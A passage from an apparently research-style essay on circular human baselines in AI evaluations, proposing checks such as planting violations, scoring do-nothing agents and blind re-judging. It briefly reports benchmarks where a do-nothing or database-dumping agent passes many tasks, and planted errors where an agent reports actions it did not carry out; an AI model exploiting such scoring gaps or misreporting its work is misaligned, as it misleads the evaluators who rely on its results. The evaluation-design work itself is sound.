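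Hui and colleagues reduced this effect by hiding their interest in copyright, but their participants still knew they were in a study. The effect may be larger in ScrapeBench, which put buttons for the terms of service next to the decision. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. Shopping for software is a different task, but that rate is far below the 38.9%. People scraping websites at home probably read the terms less often and break them more often than the participants did.

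Having few experts makes the result unreliable but doesn't bias it in a particular direction. The four physicians' dangerous-miss rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%. Physicians would have appeared safer than most of the nine models if Wu and colleagues had recruited only the best of the four, and more dangerous than all nine if they had recruited only the worst. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers who call a baseline "expert" to state the participants' fields of expertise, which helps readers judge whether the participants had relevant expertise but not whether there were enough of them.

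Unfamiliar tools almost always make people perform worse, and readers can seldom tell by how much. Only one of the benchmark reports in the *HumanVQA* audit gave the resolution of the screen on which people saw the images. The chest-pain study does describe its interface in detail. Its physicians would probably miss fewer dangerous conditions if they read records in their own language on their own hospital's system, so the five models with lower miss rates may not be safer than these physicians are at work. Wu and colleagues plan a larger study in which physicians from several hospitals will each work in their own language.

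## Tests that expose a circular human baseline

The table compares thirteen human baselines from security, medicine and coding. The last column gives the side that the design favours.

| Human baseline | Records left out | Source of the correct answers | Could the people fail? | Side favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOCpilot's security analysts | Incidents not marked "Complete" | Written rules, with approvals from the study's own mapping | No | People |
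| Clinicians' recorded treatment | Depends on the benchmark | The same clinicians' actions | No | People |
| Staff actions reviewed for RealICU | Labels on which reviewers disagreed | Senior physicians who knew the outcome | Yes | Unclear |
| Clinicians in Sepsis-3 studies | None, but unsuspected cases count as healthy | Clinicians' own orders and organ scores | No | People |
| First readers of Danish mammograms | None, but cancers found after two years are missing | Diagnoses after a recall or within two years | Yes | People, slightly |
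| Human patches in SWE-bench Verified | Unmerged changes and patches that fixed nothing their tests could detect | Tests written with the patch | No | People |
| The same patches in METR's review | Unmerged changes | Maintainers who did not know the author | Yes | People |
| Human times in METR's time horizons | Failed attempts | Each task's own scoring | Only by being slow | People |
| Fastest teams in Cybench | All other teams, and challenges nobody solved | Text hidden in the software | Only by being slow | People |
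| Experts on GPQA Diamond | Most questions the experts got wrong | The question writers | Rarely | People |
| Developers compared with Copilot | Places where they made no mistake | Their mistake and its later correction | They could not succeed | AI |
| Volunteers choosing pictures or scraping websites | None known | Copyright notices and website rules | Yes | Unclear |
| Emergency physicians diagnosing chest pain | Rushed cases | The hospital's discharge diagnosis | Yes | Probably AI |

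Of the baselines that could produce just one result, only the Copilot study's favours the AI system. Circular baselines may therefore make AI look too dangerous more often than too safe, although these cases are not a random sample.

The tests below check for the defects listed in the middle columns. A reader can run some of them with just a published paper, but others require the raw records and the scoring software.

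### Trace each verdict to its source

This test needs only patience:

1. Take one human result, such as "this analyst did not break the approval rule", and list every piece of information behind it.
2. Write down who or what produced each piece.
3. Ask whether any of it would have been different if the person had broken the rule.
4. Count the records before and after every step, and note why each one dropped out.

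A human baseline is circular if the person's score would have been the same had they behaved differently, or if the correct answer comes from the person it is used to judge. It is also a warning sign if a paper doesn't report how many cases were removed at each step, because a filter may have removed the violations.

In SOCpilot, an analyst's approval can be traced only to the mapping contract, which would have supplied the same approval for an analyst who never asked. Barbieri and colleagues checked the conversion of the records thoroughly, and found that all 1,147 tasks received an action from the catalogue and none matched two actions equally well. These results show that every task could be converted, but they don't show that a violation would still be visible after conversion.

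Their counts also start from the 200 selected incidents. To qualify, a case had to be closed, contain tasks that the software could convert, and add to the variety of alerts. The task requirement may also filter by outcome, since a case would drop out of the sample if the analyst acted in a hurry and recorded nothing.

When a test gives the same result every time, there is good reason to trace how that result was produced. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a program that decides whether an AI agent should act or hand the case over. In 6,771 test decisions, it handed over every time, as if it had learned nothing. The researchers found that they had cut the simulated conversations short, and that the scoring software gave credit only if the agent or the customer had ended the conversation. Handing over ended it automatically, so no other choice could earn credit. They concluded that the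 result could not be used to judge the program's ability to choose.

When the records are numerical, the two-step test for sepsis labels can do part of the tracing automatically.

### Plant violations in the raw records

An evaluator can measure what the scoring misses by adding violations on purpose. The evaluator copies some human records that seem clean, puts one known violation into each copy, and sends the originals and copies through every step that the real records went through. Other copies should get a harmless change, such as a different order of fields, to check that the scoring does not react to editing alone. If the planted violations go undetected, a low measured violation rate is weak evidence that the humans rarely committed violations.

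Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used this method on AI agents working in a simulated hospital record system. The tasks came from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks written by physicians, plus 15 additional tasks about replacing magnesium or potassium. Ghafouri started with 193 correct sequences of actions, 137 from AI agents and 56 from scripts, and made 416 copies with one error each and 60 with harmless edits.

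Three scoring methods were then used to detect the errors. The benchmark's own grader compares an agent's answers and orders with what the task requires. A rule-based checker tracks the agent's steps. Six language models also acted as judges, and the table shows their majority verdict when they could see the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data it received.

| Planted error | Copies | Grader | Checker | Majority of judges |
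|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the data | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but not carried out | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
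| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader has the best overall detection rate, but it missed every skipped laboratory check. If a hospital used it to compare how often doctors and an AI system skip these checks, both would appear to have a violation rate of zero. An evaluator therefore needs a detection rate for each kind of violation, because an average can hide a kind that is always missed. The checker and the judges together caught 97% of the errors, and all three methods together caught every error.

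The correct originals are as important as the faulty copies. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct originals, so a high detection rate would have meant little. Ghafouri's main measure, paired discrimination, takes this into account:

Δ = share of pairs where only the faulty version is flagged − share where only the correct version is flagged

A judge that flags everything scores zero. The judges scored −0.01 on errors that left the final answer unchanged when they saw only that answer, and 0.75 overall when they saw the full sequence of actions and data.

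These detection rates apply to single errors in AI and scripted runs. Violations in human records may be harder to find, because people who break a rule sometimes have a reason to hide it.

A much smaller version of the test can also be useful. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examines the scoring of τ-bench (tau-bench), in which AI agents serve customers of a simulated airline or shop. The researchers needed no new AI runs. They replayed a successful run, which got full marks, and then scored two altered copies of it. The copy with one corrupted database entry and the copy with a wrong answer both scored zero.

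Evaluators should plant violations in the earliest form of the record that they can reach, because converting the record can remove them. If an evaluator adds an isolation without approval to a converted SOCpilot record, the verifier will probably catch it, and the human arm will seem to pass the test. But an evaluator who tries to plant the same violation in the original case file will find nothing to change, because the files don't contain approvals. The mapping contract then adds an approval, which removes the violation.

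The detection rate can also correct the human result. If the scoring catches a share d of the planted violations and raises no false alarms, then

true violation rate ≈ observed rate / d

For example, if the scoring catches 15 of 20 planted violations and staff have an observed rate of 6%, their true rate is about 8%. The same correction widens the interval when no violations are observed. With no violations in 200 records, the usual upper limit is 1.88%, but it rises to about 3.8% if the scoring catches half of all violations, about 19% if it catches a tenth, and 100% if it catches none.

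### Score someone who does nothing

A trivial agent is a program with no skill at the task, such as one that always gives an empty answer. If it scores well, the benchmark rewards something other than skill.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Many of the airline tasks involve a request that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The software counts these tasks as passed if the database stays the same, so an agent that never reads the request also passes. The do-nothing agent passed 6% of the retail tasks, though *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* gives the figure as 5 in 115 (4.3%). An agent that dumped the whole database into its answer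 passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

Later versions of τ-bench have fixed other faults, but an agent that does nothing can probably still pass some tasks. Sierra, which made the original, included many corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks in *τ³-Bench*. Its announcement mentions wrong expected actions and tighter scoring, but not the do-nothing agent. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes the scoring in the March 2026 software release. Airline scores still depend on the final database and any required output, so an agent that does nothing should still pass a task that requires neither a change nor an answer. For retail, 40 of the 114 tasks now have extra conditions that a language model checks.

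Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. Some of the removed tasks had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy did not allow. A person who followed the policy would have failed these tasks.

Evaluators can test a human arm in the same way by adding an imaginary employee with an empty record. If that employee does as well as the real staff, the measure cannot distinguish good conduct from no conduct. In SOCpilot, an analyst who did nothing would have no violations, because the only rule that required an action never applied to these incidents. The analysts' violation rate would have been the same if nobody had come to work. (Their task coverage would not, which is why a study should report both.)

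### Swap the human and AI records

In a fair comparison, the verdict on a piece of work does not depend on who did it. To test this, an evaluator reformats some human records as AI output and scores them as if a model had produced them. The evaluator also enters some AI output as human records and puts it through every step used to prepare the human data. If any verdict changes, the evaluation treats human and AI work differently.

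The swap should remove any information that only one side had, such as the approvals that SOCpilot's mapping contract gives the analysts. If someone entered the models' 35 rejected isolations as analysts' tasks, the contract would approve them and they would no longer count as violations. If someone submitted the analysts' 191 isolations as a model's proposals, without those approvals, all 191 would count as violations.

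The models' 431 restorations would remain violations in either format, because the contract contains no approval for restoring a machine. A swap therefore shows which part of a difference comes from unequal scoring, but not whether the shared scoring rules are good.

Some benchmarks run human work through the same evaluation as AI work from the start. In *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), an AI system has to build a complete customer-service agent from a company's records, and the agent then serves simulated customers. The researchers also tested an agent written by experts, which passed 82.2% of the simulations, compared with 23.9% for the best AI-built agent. If they had declared the expert agent correct, it would have scored 100%, like the human patches in SWE-bench. The 82.2% is more informative, although the experts presumably knew the benchmark better than an ordinary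 developer would.

### Leave people out of their own answer key

When the same experts set the answer key and supply the human baseline, an evaluator can score each expert against a key made only from the other experts' answers. If an expert's score drops sharply once their own answers no longer count toward the key, the original score was partly circular.

Voting does not remove the problem. Suppose three doctors each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and their majority answer becomes the answer key. Suppose also that an AI system is right 80% of the time.

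| Answer key | Doctor's score | AI system's score |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of all three doctors | 84% | 74% |
| The other two doctors, where they agree | 76% | 76% |

Under the majority vote, the doctor seems ten points better than the AI system only because the doctor has a vote and the system doesn't. Leaving out the doctor's vote makes their scores equal again. Both scores are a little below 80% because the other two doctors sometimes make the same mistake. This method also loses the questions on which those two doctors disagree, about a third in this example, so it works better with a larger panel.

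RealICU applied the same idea to hospital staff by having outside physicians judge their recorded actions.

A human score can also be higher than errors in the answer key should allow. If a tenth of the reference answers are wrong, a person who is always right should score about 90%. For BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, Zhu and colleagues helpfully report both the error rate of the reference queries (11.65%) and a human expert's score (92.96%). At that error rate, a perfect expert should score about 88%.

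A faulty query can return the right data by luck, and the error rate comes from a sample of 500 tasks that may differ from those the expert did. Either could explain the expert's score of 92.96%. But the expert may also have misread ambiguous questions in the same way as the people who wrote the key. An evaluator should find out which explanation is right before using the score as a human expert baseline.

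### Hide who did the work

In blind re-judging, new assessors should receive human and AI work in the same format and in random order, and be able to reject both. If the human work had a perfect score before the review but not after, the perfect score came from the old standard, as it did for the merged patches that maintainers reviewed for METR.

*A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) describes a blind comparison of times instead of finished work. The AI system in the study warns intensive-care staff when a patient may need treatment. The researchers paired the start of each recorded treatment with one of the system's alerts if the two were more than an hour apart. Without knowing which time was which, three physicians rated how appropriate a warning would have been at each time, from 1 to 5, and chose the better time, both or neither.

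The "neither" option is useful because the staff and the AI system could both have been wrong. But the physicians saw the two times in chronological order. When no alert matched a treatment, the researchers used an earlier alert if there was one, so the physicians may often have guessed that the earlier time was the AI system's. A random order would have made guessing harder. The comparison also starts from treatments that staff gave, so it leaves out patients they should have treated but didn't.

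Blind reviewers can judge only what they can see, so they could not settle the question of the missing approvals in SOCpilot.

### Compare the human rate with outside measurements

Evaluators can look for a violation rate from similar workers, measured by a method that could record failures, such as sensors, unannounced observers or audits with complete logs. They can then calculate how likely the human arm's result would be at that rate.

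For example, if outside audits find violations in 5% of cases, the chance of finding none in 200 independent cases is

0.95^200 ≈ 0.000035

or about 1 in 28,500. Either the people in the human arm are far more careful than their colleagues elsewhere, or the records cannot show their violations. The calculation can't distinguish between these explanations, but it tells the evaluator to investigate.

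The outside rate needs to cover the same kind of rule as the baseline it checks. The German trauma registry is useful for checking a baseline in which clinicians seem to follow guidelines almost perfectly, but not for checking how often security analysts wait for approval.

### Put bounds on the dropped cases

Sometimes an evaluator knows how many cases a filter removed but not what happened in them. The true violation rate for all the cases then lies between two extremes. At one extreme, none of the dropped cases contained a violation, and at the other, all of them did. With n kept cases, v violations among them and m dropped cases, this gives

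v / (n + m) ≤ violation rate ≤ (v + m) / (n + m)

With no violations in 200 kept cases and 50 dropped ones of unknown status, the rate lies between 0 and 50/250, or 20%. The upper limit rises quickly as more cases go missing:

| Dropped cases | Highest possible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 800 | 80% |

These limits describe only the cases themselves and do not include sampling error. An ordinary confidence interval accounts for sampling error but ignores the dropped cases, so the interval of 0 to 1.88% would be the same whether the filter had removed ten cases or 800.

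Even wide bounds can show which group had more violations. Suppose that in 200 kept cases, staff had no violations and an AI system had 72. Staff could have more violations overall only if they alone broke the rule in more than 72 of the dropped cases. If the filter removed 50 cases, it cannot have reversed the result.

A small check can narrow the range a lot. If an evaluator picks ten of the 50 dropped cases at random and finds no violations, it is unlikely that more than 11 of the 50 contain one, because with 12 the chance of missing them all would be below 5%. The upper limit then falls from 20% to 11/250, or 4.4%. The ten cases must be chosen at random, since the files that are easiest to find may also be the least likely to contain violations.

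The bounds fail if the kept cases cannot show violations, because those cases must then be counted as unknown even though their files are available. In SOCpilot, this applies to the 191 incidents with an isolation. If the filter had also removed 50 incidents, the violation rate could be anything from 0 to (191 + 50)/250, or 96.4%. An evaluator should therefore plant violations in the kept records to check that they can be detected before calculating any bounds.

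### What the checklists would catch

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines using a checklist they based on research about measurement and AI evaluation. The checklist covers a baseline's design, execution and reporting. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

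Better documentation helps readers find circularity, but it does not prevent it. Barbieri and colleagues openly describe how they built SOCpilot's human baseline, so a reviewer who checked only for a description would have passed it. A checklist catches circularity only if it prompts reviewers to ask whether the people in the baseline could have failed.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, has one item on human baselines and another on trivial agents. Of the ten well-known benchmarks they checked, six reported a result for people or another non-AI baseline, and only one reported a result for a trivial agent. The item on human baselines would not catch circularity, because a benchmark gets the point for reporting a human result, no matter how the researchers selected it. Cybench gets the point although its human times come from the fastest teams. The item on trivial agents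 is more useful, because an evaluator can extend it to an empty human record.

Zhu and colleagues also recommend an oracle solver, a program or stored solution that completes every task and so proves the tasks are possible. They are right to accept SWE-bench's merged patches for this purpose while giving the benchmark no point for a human baseline.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a July 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends using baselines such as human performance to judge whether a score is good or bad, and says the baselines should be validated and "statistically robust".

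A proper validation would catch a circular baseline, but the document does not explain how to validate a baseline. Statistical robustness does not help, because a larger sample cannot change a score that is zero by construction. The document also recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for all outputs. This recommendation is about comparing models with each other, but applying it to people as well would expose some unequal treatment.

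Most of the comparisons in the table at the start are also outside the document's scope, which excludes AI agents, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results. For agents, the document refers evaluators to several other guides, including the one by Zhu and colleagues.

A few extra questions would make any of these checklists better at finding circular baselines:

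- Could every human record have shown a violation, and did someone plant one to find out?
- How many records did each filter remove, and did the choice depend on how the case ended?
- Did the people in the human arm help to determine the correct answers?
- Did the human and AI results go through the same steps before scoring?

### Repairs, from cheapest to most expensive

1. **Rename the human arm.** If the people could not break the rules, the row in the results table should say "rule reference" instead of "human baseline", and "not measurable" instead of 0%. This costs almost nothing and is possible even after publication. It leaves the comparisons between models intact.

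2. **Recover the dropped cases and missing logs.** Software projects often keep rejected changes, and an organisation may have approval times in its email or telephone records. The main costs are staff time and privacy. SOCpilot's raw files could not leave the financial organisation, so its own employees would have to match approvals to incidents. If the cases are gone but their number is known, the evaluator can at least calculate bounds.

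3. **Have new assessors judge the work.** This avoids an answer key made by the people under study, but expert time is expensive. At least two senior physicians labelled each of RealICU's 930 windows, which makes at least 1,860 readings. At five minutes each, that would take 155 hours.

4. **Recruit people to do the task.** A live human arm can record violations that old files cannot. For volunteers, the cost may be modest: paying the 180 participants in the scraping study $9 each came to $1,620. Experienced doctors or security analysts would cost far more.

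5. **Randomise real work.** A security centre could randomly assign new incidents to its usual procedure or to one with AI-drafted plans, and log every approval in both groups. This measures people at their own jobs, with real stakes and colleagues. It also requires the centre to change how it works, and rare failures need very large groups, like the 106,000 women in the Swedish screening trial.

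The repairs that take more work do not replace the easier ones. If the centre randomised its incidents but its software still filled in every approval automatically, both groups would have a violation rate of zero.
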